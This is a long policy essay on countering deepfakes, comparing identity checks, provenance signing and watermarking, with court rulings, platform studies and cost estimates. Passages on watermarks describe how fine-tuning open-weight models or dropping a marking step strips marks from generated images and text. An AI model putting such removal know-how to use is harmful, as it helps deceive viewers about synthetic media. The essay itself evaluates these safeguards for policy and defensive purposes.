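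This is a good argument about ordinary misuse. A teenager who makes a fake picture of a teacher with a popular app probably won't research how to remove the watermark, and neither will most people who share an AI picture of a storm because they think it is real. Marks can be useful in these cases even though a determined person could remove them. But the argument doesn't explain away the audit results, because the labels went missing there without any attacker. Platforms could fix many of those failures by reading metadata they already receive.

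Even if a platform labels 90% of the fakes from careless posters, most of the harm can remain. Suppose people post 1,000 fakes, of which 900 come from careless posters and 100 from determined ones. The platform labels 90% of the careless posters' fakes and none of the determined posters', so it labels 810 fakes, or 81%. But if each fake from a determined poster gets 20 times as many views, only 28% of all views are of labelled fakes. A political campaign that pays someone to remove a watermark will probably also pay to spread the video.

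Marks work better for people who are willing to check. Lead Stories notes that fact-checkers treat a SynthID watermark as very strong evidence that someone used AI to make or alter a file. When OpenAI released its checker in May 2026, the company acknowledged that no single technique was enough, but Indicator still welcomed the tool as a help to investigators and the public. The newspaper editor can use such a checker on the mayor's clip even if the platform shows no label. But if the clip came from a generator that never adds marks, the checker will detect nothing, and she will have to phone the mayor's office and look for witnesses at the restaurant.

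## What each approach costs in privacy and lawful speech

Both approaches burden people who have never made a harmful fake. An identity check collects details about everyone who posts, and a provenance record can reveal who took a genuine photograph and where. Most court rulings on these burdens concern identity checks, which South Korean judges have examined in unusual detail.

### Why South Korea's court struck down the real-name law

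In December 2009 and January 2010, three people tried to post replies on YouTube's Korean site and two news sites without verifying their identities. The sites wouldn't let them, so they complained to the Constitutional Court of Korea. Media Today, an online news publisher that had to start verifying its users in April 2010, also filed a complaint. By then the verification law covered sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day, and the regulator's list had grown from 37 sites in 2008 to 167.

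The court held that the constitution protects the freedom to speak without disclosing one's identity to anyone, including the website. It rejected the regulator's argument that the law left anonymity intact because readers never saw anyone's real name. A law that allows only traceable pseudonyms therefore restricts anonymous speech, and the government has to justify that restriction. But the judges did not regard the identity check as censorship, because it applied to every post regardless of content and no official decided what people could publish.

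The court first accepted that the law had a legitimate aim and a sensible way of pursuing it. The government wanted to reduce abuse, defamation and illegal posts. Users who know that the police can find them may take more care, and victims can learn whom to sue.

The law failed the next test, which was whether the government could achieve the same aim less intrusively. Police could already trace many posters through their internet addresses. An offender could avoid this by borrowing someone else's computer, but he could also get past an identity check by entering someone else's name and registration number. Victims could also sue, or ask a site to remove or temporarily block a post. The judges noted that the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan managed without such a law.

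The court also found the law too broad, saying it treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". Read literally, the law covered people who only read a message board. The regulator decided which sites had to comply by estimating visitor numbers, which nobody could calculate accurately. Each site had to keep a poster's identity data until six months after the post came down, so it might have to keep the data forever if the post stayed up.

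Finally, the court weighed the benefits against the harm. The benefits looked small, because users could move to foreign sites. Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* reports that Google had turned off uploads and comments on Korean YouTube instead of checking identities, and that users got round this by changing their country setting. The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. The harm looked larger. People unsure what the law prohibited would probably stay silent if they had to give their names first, and foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all on sites that relied on one. The court unanimously struck the law down on 23 August 2012.

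The argument about less intrusive methods matters most for deepfakes, but it is weaker today than it was in 2012. It depends on the police being able to trace a poster afterwards, and in the recent crackdown on online sex crimes, platforms answered only 58% of the South Korean police's requests for data. A new identity law might not help much either, because the government would have to enforce it against the same foreign platforms.

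For almost ten years after the judgment ended the real-name law, the authorities could still find out who somebody was without asking a judge. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, explains that South Korean law let telecommunications operators share personal data with prosecutors and investigators without a warrant and without telling the user. The Constitutional Court did not rule this unconstitutional until July 2022.

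### Election posts and public message boards

South Korea kept a separate identity check for elections. During a campaign, news sites had to verify the real name of anyone who posted support for or opposition to a candidate or party, and to delete posts without a verification mark. In the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), the majority found that people would censor themselves for fear of political retaliation, just when free debate mattered most. The government had pointed only to an abstract possibility that the check would reduce unlawful posts, and other laws already punished slander of candidates.

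Three justices dissented, stressing that the rule applied only for a short time, only on news sites and only to posts about candidates or parties. Readers saw a mark showing that the site had verified the poster, but not the poster's name. The dissenters also worried that during a campaign, a false story could spread too fast for debate to correct it. A convincing deepfake released the night before a vote would strengthen that worry.

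The Constitutional Court of Korea upheld a still narrower identity check in its *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022). A man had tried to post on the message boards of the National Human Rights Commission, a Seoul district office and other public bodies, all of which required him to verify his identity. The majority reasoned that people discuss public business on these boards and that abuse there can disrupt a public body's work. It added that he could still criticise the same bodies anonymously elsewhere, and that the law did not generally oblige them to run message boards.

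The four dissenters drew the opposite conclusion from the boards' public role, that people criticising the state needed anonymity there more than anywhere else. The vote was five to four, but the checks would have survived even if one more justice had dissented, because the court needs six votes to strike down a law, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

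These rulings suggest that courts are more likely to uphold an identity check if people can still say the same thing anonymously elsewhere. Advertiser verification would probably do well on this test, because a person who won't show identification to buy an advertisement can still post the same message for free. A check on every social media account, like the one the Philippines proposed in January 2026, would leave people with far fewer alternatives.

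### An anonymous leaflet in Ohio

The leading American case began in 1988, when Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". Ohio required campaign literature to show the name and address of the person responsible, and the state elections commission fined her $100.

The US Supreme Court threw out the fine in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), calling anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". It held that the First Amendment protects an author's decision to remain anonymous, and that a state may restrict anonymous political speech only with a law narrowly tailored to an overriding interest. Ohio said it wanted to inform voters and prevent fraud and libel. The justices replied that an unknown private citizen's name does little to help readers judge whether to believe a leaflet.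 A verified name has the same problem when it belongs to a stranger, such as John Miller. Ohio already had a law against false campaign statements, and its naming rule applied even to leaflets that were entirely true.

The ruling doesn't settle whether an American state could make platforms check identities privately. Ohio had required people to give their real names publicly, and the justices said a more limited identification requirement might be justifiable. South Korea's court went further by protecting people from having to give their names even to the website. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private company such as Facebook may insist on real names.

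### Did South Koreans post less after 2007?

Judges can assume that an identity check will silence some people, but researchers need evidence that it does. They can't count the posts that people decided not to write, so they usually look for a drop in the number of posts after a rule takes effect.

In *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) studied message boards on a popular South Korean portal and found fewer posts and replies after the real-name law took effect. Posts came from fewer internet addresses, and people deleted more of what they had written. Fewer people wrote more than five posts a day, and more people wrote less than one a day.

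Cho and Kim, who also studied the law's effect on swearing, concluded that it had no lasting effect on participation. They point out that the earlier study had a small sample and covered only the ten days before and the ten days after the law. Their own figures for the nickname site depend heavily on the period studied.

| Period on each side of the law | Posts | People posting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days (Woo and colleagues, another site) | Fell | Fewer internet addresses |
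| 3 weeks | 462 to 388 a day (down 16%) | 122 to 117 a day (no clear change) |
| 60 days | 20,083 to 18,132 a month (down 10%) | 1,943 to 1,871 a month (down 4%) |
| 6 months | 18,269 to 44,473 a month (up 143%) | 1,626 to 3,870 a month (up 138%) |

The two studies agree that people wrote less in the first few weeks. The six-month figures include the run-up to a presidential election, which probably drew in far more people than the law could have driven away. These figures show that the law did not stop a lively political debate, but they can't show how much livelier the debate would have been without it.

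The 60-day result also depends on the comparison. In the same weeks of 2006, posts on the nickname site rose by 72%. If they would have risen that much in 2007 without the law, the law cut posting by almost half, rather than by 10%. But over six months, the same method suggests that the law increased posting, because the rise in 2007 was twice as large as in 2006. Neither conclusion is reliable, because the news affects how much people write so strongly.

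Return rates provide a better clue than the total number of participants. Of the 2,545 people who posted on the nickname site in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the month after it. In 2006, the year before, 37% had returned over a similar period. At that rate, about 160 more people would have come back. On the newspaper forum, where everyone already used real names, the return rate rose from 43% to 54%. The law may therefore have had a chilling effect on the nickname site, driving away some regular users while new arrivals kept the total steady.

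Most large sites had already checked their members' identities at sign-up, so the law also changed less than its name suggests. Introducing checks on a platform that had never asked for identification could deter many more people.

### Location labels on Weibo and X

More recent studies look at rules that disclose users' locations. A location reveals much less than a name, but under these rules every reader can see it. On 28 April 2022 the Chinese platform Weibo suddenly began showing a location beside every post and comment, based on the user's internet address. It showed the province for people in China and the country for everyone else. The Chinese authorities said such labels would counter misinformation and foreign interference.

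Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, tracked 165 government and media accounts, saving the leading comments about every five minutes to catch many before censors could delete them. After disclosure began, overseas users' comments on international news briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post. But comments on local news by people from other provinces fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post and stayed low, and a smaller share of the comments were critical.

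Yang and Xu think that people feared other users more than the state. Replies that insulted someone's home region increased sharply after the change. They also found that commenting dropped less and recovered faster among people discussing their own province. If people had mainly feared the police, these locals should have been the most cautious, since local officials could punish them most easily.

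The locals' quicker recovery is good evidence, but their initial drop was too close to the outsiders' to be good evidence as well. Their comments fell 92%, from 1.85 to 0.15 per post, compared with 93% for outsiders. Fear of the authorities could have contributed to the initial drop in both groups, even if insults explain why the outsiders stayed away.

Some criticism moved elsewhere. Li, Xu and Guo (2026), in *Location, Location, Reaction*, found that the labels reduced negative comments under government accounts but increased them under other accounts, especially in reposts. The study covered more than 160,000 comments, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Professor Xu examines the effects of mandatory IP disclosure on online criticism*. Officials who read only the comments under their own posts could mistake this shift for greater public satisfaction with the government.

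X introduced a milder version in November 2025. A user's profile now shows the country or region where X believes the account operates. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. For half of them, X's label showed a location outside the United States. Over the next 14 weeks, these accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the trend of the accounts with matching locations.

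Some of that loss was probably welcome, because the accounts with mismatched locations had posted more scams, cryptocurrency promotions and misleading content before the change. Afterwards they sent 16.9% fewer toxic replies to people in the United States. The overall fall in posting was concentrated among accounts in Africa (29.2%) and Asia (24.4%), while accounts in Europe showed no clear change. Chuai and colleagues suggest that accounts in Europe are more likely to belong to Americans who have moved.

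However, a count of posts doesn't show whether the lost posts were scams or lawful opinions. Accounts that X flagged as possibly using a VPN, which hides a user's real internet address, cut their activity by 26.3%. Both con artists and exiles hiding from their governments might use a VPN. Chuai and colleagues warn that a mismatch doesn't prove deception, and that location labels can reduce privacy and stigmatise whole regions. They want platforms to let users contest a wrong location.

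### Stated fears and measured silence

Han and Kim (2011), in *Effectiveness of the Internet Real-Name Verification Law*, surveyed South Koreans while the law was in force. People who disliked the law were more inclined to censor themselves or switch to other services, including foreign ones. Opposition was strongest among the young, the progressive and those who took part most in online debate. If they had all followed through, the forums would have lost many of their most active contributors, but the survey measured only intentions, which people don't always act on.

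Fear of exposure in China extends beyond dissidents. In 2023 Weibo adopted a policy of publicly showing influential users' real names. Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023) describes a patriotic commentator with more than two million followers who considered closing his account. The government had long been able to identify him, but he now worried that readers who disliked one of his opinions would organise complaints to his employer and get him fired.

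The clearest measurements of self-censorship come from research on a law that punished speech instead of identifying speakers. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) studied seven million tweets from Hong Kong users before and after the 2020 national security law. Compared with a control group, these users were over a third more likely to delete or restrict their accounts and more than twice as likely to delete old posts. They also wrote less and less about topics that mainland China censors.

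Identity checks make people easier to punish. Their effects can differ widely, partly because how much they frighten people depends on what the authorities punish. A Hong Kong activist who has to register her name has much more to fear than a Belgian who posts about gardening. A government can also pass a harsher speech law years after everyone has registered.

### Who has the most to lose from being identified?

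Critics of the government are the obvious example, even in a democracy. Park Dae-sung published nearly 300 posts about South Korea's economy under the name Minerva in 2008 and early 2009. He predicted the fall of the bank Lehman Brothers and the crash of the South Korean currency. The government claimed that his posts had cost the country billions of dollars, and as Caragliano recounts, prosecutors sought up to five years in prison. A court acquitted him in April 2009, but only after he had been arrested and tried.

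A platform's own real-name rule can harm activists even if no one learns who they are. On Egypt's election day in November 2010, Facebook removed "We are all Khaled Said", an Egyptian page in memory of a man killed by police, because its administrator used a pseudonym. The administrator had been asking the page's more than 400,000 followers to document election fraud. Facebook restored the page only after someone in the United States agreed to stand in as administrator. Caragliano notes that hostile governments can exploit such rules by reporting activists who use false names.

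Other people fear someone they know. In *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, WITNESS director Gregory (2023) gives survivors of domestic violence as an example of people who need anonymity. A public real name could lead a violent former husband to a woman's new town, while a name known only to the platform would protect her as long as he couldn't obtain the platform's records.

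Victims of deepfakes may need anonymity too. A student who wants to warn others about a fake nude of herself might be afraid to use her own name, because anyone who read the warning could look for the picture. Identity binding would help her find the person who made it, but it would also make it harder for her to talk about what happened.

### Stolen identity records

In July 2011, hackers stole personal information about roughly 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of about 49 million people. The stolen data included names, mobile phone numbers and email addresses, according to Index on Censorship (2011). The government responded by planning to scrap the real-name system, a year before the court struck it down.

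Caragliano blames the real-name policy for creating stores of data that attracted hackers. The law did require sites to keep such data, but sites may have held some of what was stolen for other reasons. Most large sites already checked identities before 2007, and the regulator didn't count social networks as message boards, so Cyworld may have fallen partly outside the law. The theft still shows how much harm a breach of a large identity database can cause, whether the government or the company decided to create it.

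A smaller theft can do more harm to each victim. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that an attack on an outside customer service company might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Victims can change a stolen password, but not their date of birth or face. Criminals can also use a stolen document to pass identity checks on other platforms, which can make those checks less reliable.

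The risk grows with the time a site keeps its records. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing them. If the site deletes each record after six months, the chance that thieves get a particular user's record is about 1%. If it keeps the record for ten years, the chance is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

and after 30 years it is about 45%. This is why the South Korean judges were right to worry about posts that never come down. Almost all the victims would be innocent as well. On a site with 10 million registered users, of whom 10,000 had posted a harmful fake, 999 of every 1,000 stolen records would belong to somebody else.

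A platform could delete the identity document as soon as it has checked it and keep only the name. Anyone who stole the platform's records would then get less, but the name would still link the user to her account. If the platform deleted the name as well, a victim could no longer learn whom to sue. An anonymous credential avoids the need for a database of identities, but it also keeps victims from learning whom to sue.

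### What a signed photograph can reveal

Provenance records can expose people without any central database, because the information travels with the file. Suppose a woman films police officers beating a man outside her kitchen window. Her phone could record the time, its exact location and its model. If she posts the file with this record attached, the police can work out which building she lives in. Ordinary metadata can reveal the same things, but a signature makes them harder to deny, because she can't plausibly say that someone else changed the location.

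Platforms have often protected people like her by accident. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test stripped out the provenance metadata, which was bad for viewers but would have protected her. California will require large platforms to show provenance data starting in January 2027, so someone who has never thought about metadata could then reveal more than she used to without changing what she does.

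Signing keys create a less obvious risk. If a camera signs every picture and video with the same key and certificate, anyone can tell that they came from the same camera. The woman might post the police video from an anonymous account, years after posting a picture of her daughter's birthday cake under her own name. The police could connect the two even if neither file contained her name.

Gregory's main principle is that viewers need to know how a file was made, but that telling them shouldn't require revealing who made it. He wants laws to forbid systems from including personal data by default. He would accept a legal duty to disclose AI generation in some cases, but thinks people should always be free to choose whether to attach provenance to other media. C2PA doesn't require anyone to disclose their identity, and Gregory wants that to remain true as more companies adopt it. He warns that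 governments could otherwise use these systems to collect personal information and suppress dissent.

Each safeguard gives up something that viewers, victims or investigators might want.

| Safeguard | Whom it helps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No personal data by default | Users who never look at the settings | An easy way to find the maker of a harmful file |
| Optional records for camera pictures | Witnesses who can't safely sign | A missing record proves nothing |
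| Redacting the place, time or name | Sources in footage that a newsroom publishes | Viewers can't check those details themselves |
| The same key in many cameras | Owners who don't want anyone to link their pictures | One stolen key casts doubt on the pictures from all those cameras |
| A new certificate for each picture | The same owners | The camera needs a steady supply, and the issuer may know which camera received each one |

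If 100,000 cameras share a signing key, a signature shows only that one of them took the picture. But if somebody extracts the key from a single camera, checking tools have to reject its signatures, and 99,999 honest owners lose the benefit of signing their pictures. Using a new certificate for each picture avoids this problem, but the police can then also ask the company that issues the certificates for a name.

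Redaction is probably the best choice for footage that passes through a newsroom, because an editor can confirm the woman's address before removing it. But most witnesses don't know an editor, and some countries restrict redaction, as India does for synthetic content.

### When unsigned footage looks suspicious

Some people can't sign their footage because they have an old phone or a signature would put them in danger. Gregory worries that the public will come to treat unsigned footage as false. A citizen journalist who avoided signing for safety would then lose credibility, while a foreign state broadcaster that signed everything would gain it, however unreliable its reporting.

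This suspicion could become more reasonable as signing spreads. Suppose people post 1,000 genuine videos of a protest and 50 fakes, and none of the fakes has a camera signature.

| Genuine videos with a signature | Genuine videos without one | Chance that an unsigned video is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 95% |
| 90% | 100 | 67% |
| 99% | 10 | 17% |

A viewer who dismisses unsigned videos will usually be wrong when few people sign and usually right when nearly everyone does. But even when nearly everyone signs, the ten genuine videos he dismisses may come from the people with the best reasons to hide. The figures apply to viewers who know nothing else about a video. A journalist who can compare it with other footage of the same street has much less reason to rely on the signature.

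## What still works when anyone can run a generator?

People can doubt a genuine video because it lacks a camera signature, or believe a fake because it lacks an AI mark. AI-generated files without marks could become much more common, because people can run generators on their own computers, where no company can mark the output. Young and colleagues expect people to make more and more media this way. An identity check doesn't depend on the generator, but it has to cope with more abuse and with AI-run accounts.

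### Why marks depend on the operator

If the maker of the mayor's clip uses a hosted video model, the company running it can add a watermark and a signed record before sending him the clip. If he downloads an open-weight model instead, every step runs on his own machine, so he can skip the watermark and the record.

Signing is also less trustworthy on a home computer. Young and colleagues explain that the owner usually has administrator rights and can alter any program, including the one that writes C2PA records. The hardware may stop him from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using the key to sign a false statement about how he made a file. Young and colleagues warn that such records could damage trust in records that companies sign on secure servers. Phones are easier to protect because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed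 the built-in restrictions.

### Watermarks outside and inside the weights

The simplest way to watermark an open-weight model's output is to add a separate program that marks each picture after the model makes it. Anyone who runs the model can leave this program out. With an early version of the image model Stable Diffusion, this took changing one line of code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024).

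Developers can instead train the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces marked output without a separate step. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes how Stable Signature does this. Many image models first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a part called the decoder turns into pixels. The developers fine-tune the decoder (train it further) until every picture it produces contains a chosen code.

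However, users often fine-tune open-weight models too, and this can weaken the watermark even if they don't know it exists. Someone might train a model on photographs of her dog so that it can draw him. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) reports a test of such fine-tuning on 50 unmarked photographs of one type of subject. The watermark was in the part of the model that produces the compressed picture. The test covered a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture, and an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece.

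The last column of the table applies the results to the earlier example of a 100-bit watermark, where the detector needed 80 correct bits. This calculation assumes the bits are independent.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Bits still correct | Pictures the detector would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Gentle | 82% | About 75% |
| Diffusion | Aggressive | 70% | About 2% |
| Autoregressive | Gentle | 76% | About 21% |
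| Autoregressive | Aggressive | 65% | About 0.1% |

The detector always got more than the 50% of bits right that guessing would, so some of the signal remained in every case. But after aggressive fine-tuning, it would detect the watermark in almost none of the pictures. Putting the watermark in the decoder avoids this problem, because fine-tuning the rest of the model doesn't change the decoder. This offers less protection against someone who wants to remove the watermark, since they can change the decoder too.

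Text watermarks fade in a similar way. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that a detector found a trained-in watermark in 70% of passages after 300 steps of fine-tuning, but in only 37% after 1,500. For the best older method, the rates were 48% and 23%. All figures are at a 5% false-positive rate.

Some attempts to remove a watermark would damage the model more than they would help the user. In *OpenStamp* (2026), researchers wiped a language model's final layer, which turns its calculations into words, and retrained that layer on 800 million tokens. The model was then as unsure of each next token as if it were choosing at random among about 350. A user who tried to remove a watermark from that layer this way would be left with a nearly useless model. Fine-tuning does much less damage, so it is the more realistic threat.

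A watermark can also reach an open-weight model through its training data. *BitMark* (2025) presents an image watermark that reappears in the output of other models trained on the marked pictures. A new model trained on a hosted model's marked pictures might therefore mark its own output without anyone intending it. A detector would correctly identify that output as synthetic but could attribute it to the wrong company.

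Trained-in watermarks are still worth having because many people will use a model as they downloaded it. But the watermarks can't help with models that developers have already published without them, which will remain available.

### Who has to mark an open-weight model?

The EU's marking duty applies to AI systems, such as an app that makes pictures, not to the models inside them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that developers of general-purpose models are only encouraged to add marks at the model level. A company that builds an app from an open-weight model has to mark the app's output, but a private person who runs the same model at home does not.

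The first draft of the EU's code of practice suggested that developers train marks into open-weight models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. In April 2026, WITNESS (2026) urged the drafters not to drop this measure. Without it, nobody would have a duty to mark what private users make with open weights, even when those users deliberately spread disinformation. WITNESS wanted developers to build in the marks, people who fine-tune models to preserve them where they can, and hosting sites to make sure the models they distribute have them.

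The fine-tuning tests suggest that preserving marks will be difficult for hobbyists. It is more practical to focus on hosting sites, because there are fewer of them and they could test a model before offering it. California's duty for such sites, which begins in January 2027, will show whether this works. But people can also share weights directly or use a site in another country.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the EU code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Black Forest Labs, which publishes popular open-weight image models. Stability AI, Midjourney, xAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are not on the list. Their absence doesn't prove that they leave their output unmarked. Adobe isn't on the list either, but it announced in *Generative AI content transparency* that it would attach C2PA records automatically to supported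 AI content from August 2026.

### How many generators mark their output?

The best count of image generators that mark their output comes from before the EU duty applied. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used generators and found that 19 (38%) put machine-readable marks in their images, though five of those marked only some of them.

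| Kind of generator | Generators with marks |
|---|---|
| A company's own model in its own app | 8 of 10 |
| An app that uses another company's model through an API | 6 of 15 |
| A model or app hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 2 of 10 |
| An app that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 3 of 15 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran five popular open-weight models through Hugging Face's interface and found no marks in their output. Marks also tended to disappear when one company used another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supplied a watermarking program with some of their models, but many apps built on those models produced pictures without a detectable watermark.

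More than 19 generators may have used marks, because Rijsbosch and colleagues could check only for watermarks with a public detector. But the marks they found were often weak. Twelve of the generators used metadata, which a screenshot doesn't copy.

Almost all the apps that disclosed whose model they used had one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. If those two companies trained durable watermarks into their models, many small apps would start marking their output without doing anything themselves. That might achieve more than persuading each app separately.

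The 38% figure is probably out of date because the largest companies have since added marks. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic marks its output worldwide, not only in the EU. But smaller companies were still catching up in August 2026. Segmind, which hosts many models, described adding provenance records at its gateway as "in progress, not shipped".

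There doesn't appear to be a reliable estimate of how much abuse comes from open-weight models. Making one would require tracing each harmful file to the model that made it, which is hardest when the file has no mark. Grok, a hosted service, produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, so better controls on hosted services could prevent a lot of harm, though some users would switch to open-weight models.

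### What a missing mark tells a viewer

Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 images, of which 300 are synthetic, and a detector finds marks on 90% of the synthetic ones. That leaves 700 real images and 30 synthetic ones unmarked, so the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic is 30/730, or about 4%. The viewer can reasonably treat a missing mark as evidence that an image is real.

Now suppose that 700 of the 1,000 images are synthetic and only half of those have marks. There are then 650 unmarked images, of which 350 are synthetic, so the chance rises to about 54%. In general, if a share *s* of all images is synthetic and the detector finds marks on a share *m* of those, the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic is

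*s*(1 − *m*) / [*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)]

| Synthetic images in 1,000 | 90% of them marked | 50% of them marked |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% | 18% |
| 700 | 19% | 54% |

Either change alone raises the chance that an unmarked image is synthetic to just under 20%, and both together raise it above 50%. Viewers might not notice, because they can count the marked images but not the unmarked synthetic ones. Someone who learned to trust unmarked images when the chance was 4% might go on trusting them.

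The result from Rijsbosch and colleagues can't simply replace *m*. They counted generators, and one popular generator that marks its output may produce more pictures than dozens of small ones that don't.

These averages also combine careless users with deceptive ones. Suppose the newspaper editor collects 100 clips of politicians confessing to crimes, and 50 are fake. The people who made the fakes wanted to fool voters, so they made 45 of them with a generator that doesn't add marks. After the editor sets aside the five marked clips, 45 of the remaining 95 are fake. A missing mark therefore lowers the chance that a clip is fake only from 50% to 47%, even if 90% of ordinary AI pictures have marks.

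The editor could try a classifier, which doesn't need a mark. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, describe classifiers as the only recourse for unmarked content. They tested 36 of them on 100 difficult images and found that commercial services usually did best. They also warn against judging a tool by its accuracy alone, because 79 of their images were fake and a program that called every image fake would be 79% accurate.

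Young and colleagues think Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of real images and 95% of synthetic ones. Among the 730 unmarked images in the first example, it would flag about 29 synthetic images and 35 real ones, so most of the flagged images would be real. Among the 650 in the second, it would flag about 333 synthetic images and 15 real ones. Detectors therefore become more useful as marks become less informative, as long as the detectors remain accurate on new generators.

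### Signing real media at capture

Some people would have cameras sign real pictures instead of relying on marks on fakes, as Mosseri suggested in his memo. One big advantage is that a better image model doesn't help a forger produce a trusted camera's signature, because he still needs that camera or its key.

Old cameras are an obstacle because California's rule will cover only new ones, starting in 2028. If owners replace 10% of their cameras each year and every new one can sign, 41% of cameras will be able to sign after five years (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% after ten. People may replace phones faster, but an old phone can stay in use with a second owner. Many genuine pictures would therefore remain unsigned for years, even if everyone who could sign did.

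A screenshot of a signed photograph loses the camera's signature, even though it shows a real event. Someone can also point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake, and the signature will be valid because the camera did take that picture. A viewer who can't see the edge of the screen might think the camera had been at the event.

Editing also breaks the link to the camera unless the editing program signs its changes. Even a complete record can mislead, because, as Young and colleagues point out, photo apps may apply AI touch-ups automatically without the user realising. A careless reader might then dismiss a genuine photograph because the phone had smoothed someone's skin.

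Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, found that C2PA metadata often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the picture. This gives websites a reason to remove it. Fritz describes a smaller alternative called SEAL, which signs the metadata a file already has and publishes the public keys through the domain name system, the internet's address book. People can check a signature without contacting a company's server, so no company learns which files they are checking.

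Fritz also criticised C2PA for letting a signature pass even if its certificate had expired or been revoked. This would be a serious weakness if someone stole a camera's key, because a forger could keep using it after the theft became known. The scheme therefore needs somebody to keep the list of trusted signers up to date long after the cameras are sold.

People without signing devices would gain nothing directly, and even a device that can sign may need an internet connection to do so. Someone who films an attack during an internet shutdown can't use the most secure services, because those sign files online. Young and colleagues want more devices that can sign securely offline, partly to help people living under such shutdowns.

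Signing at capture works best for people who know in advance that they will need to prove something, such as a news photographer or an insurance inspector. It doesn't help much with the mayor's clip, because a customer who had really filmed a confession in the restaurant would probably have used whatever phone he had with him.

### What identity checks cost at scale

A platform has to check an account holder's identity only once, however many files the person posts. If the check costs $20 and an advertiser then places 10,000 advertisements, that is a fifth of a cent per advertisement. A large increase in synthetic media therefore doesn't by itself make the checks more expensive.

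According to Reuters, Meta estimated in internal documents that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion. A company that works with Google on verification quoted at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, although Meta's estimate may include other costs.

Meta could lose more revenue by blocking unverified advertisers than it would spend on verification. Its staff estimated that blocking them could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is up to $7.9 billion, about four times the cost of verification.

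Some of that money comes from scam advertisements. Reuters reported that the ones Meta considered high-risk brought in as much as $7 billion a year. Losing this revenue would hurt Meta but help the people who would have been cheated. The policy might also drive away honest advertisers, such as small businesses that don't want to wait to be checked, and that would be a real drawback.

Universal checks are possible for a large platform. Google began introducing them in 2020 and had verified more than 90% of its advertisers by 2025. Meta's documents indicated that it could introduce them in any of its markets in less than six weeks. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. He also told Reuters that 70% of the company's revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified.

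Checking everyone who posts would be a much larger job. At $20 per check, verifying a billion users would cost $20 billion. A simple automated check would probably be cheaper, since most users have no business documents to examine. But ordinary users don't pay the platform as advertisers do, and most of the people who lost privacy would have done nothing wrong.

Enforcement also has to grow with the amount of abuse. In the earlier example of a 1,000-dollar investment fraud, identity checks and more enforcement raised the expected penalty to 1,600 dollars. The authorities identified 800 of 1,000 offenders and punished 80. Suppose better generators draw in another 1,000 offenders, but the courts can still punish only 80. The expected penalty falls to 80/2,000 × 20,000 = 800 dollars, and the fraud becomes profitable again.

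Platforms can ban people faster than courts can punish them, but someone still has to decide which accounts to ban. If a platform used an unreliable AI detector to decide, it would also ban innocent people quickly.

### AI-run accounts, private messages and calls

An identity check doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent is writing the posts. Someone could pass the check and then let an agent run the account. The platform would still know whom to ban, and a court would know whom to question. But it might be harder to show what that person intended if the agent had chosen the words and pictures.

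Limits on how many accounts each person may open make it harder to fake a crowd, so they matter more as agents improve. These limits do little against one persuasive agent that privately messages thousands of people from a single account.

Private messages are difficult for both approaches. A platform may check who holds an account, but if it can't read encrypted messages, it can't look for marks in them or stop a harmful file. It has to wait for a recipient to complain. The girl in a fake nude may never receive the picture, and the boys who do may not want to report it.

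A live call gives a platform even less to check, because nobody posts a file. If a fraudster runs a voice-cloning model on his own computer, no operator can mark the audio or close his account. Phone companies can check their own customers, but they often have no relationship with a caller from abroad.

The person who receives the call can still phone back on a known number or ask for better proof than a familiar voice. Young and colleagues recommend combining voice checks with strong authentication, such as a login that requires more than one kind of proof. A bank could check the caller's voice and also require them to approve the payment in its app, so nobody would have to recognise synthetic audio.

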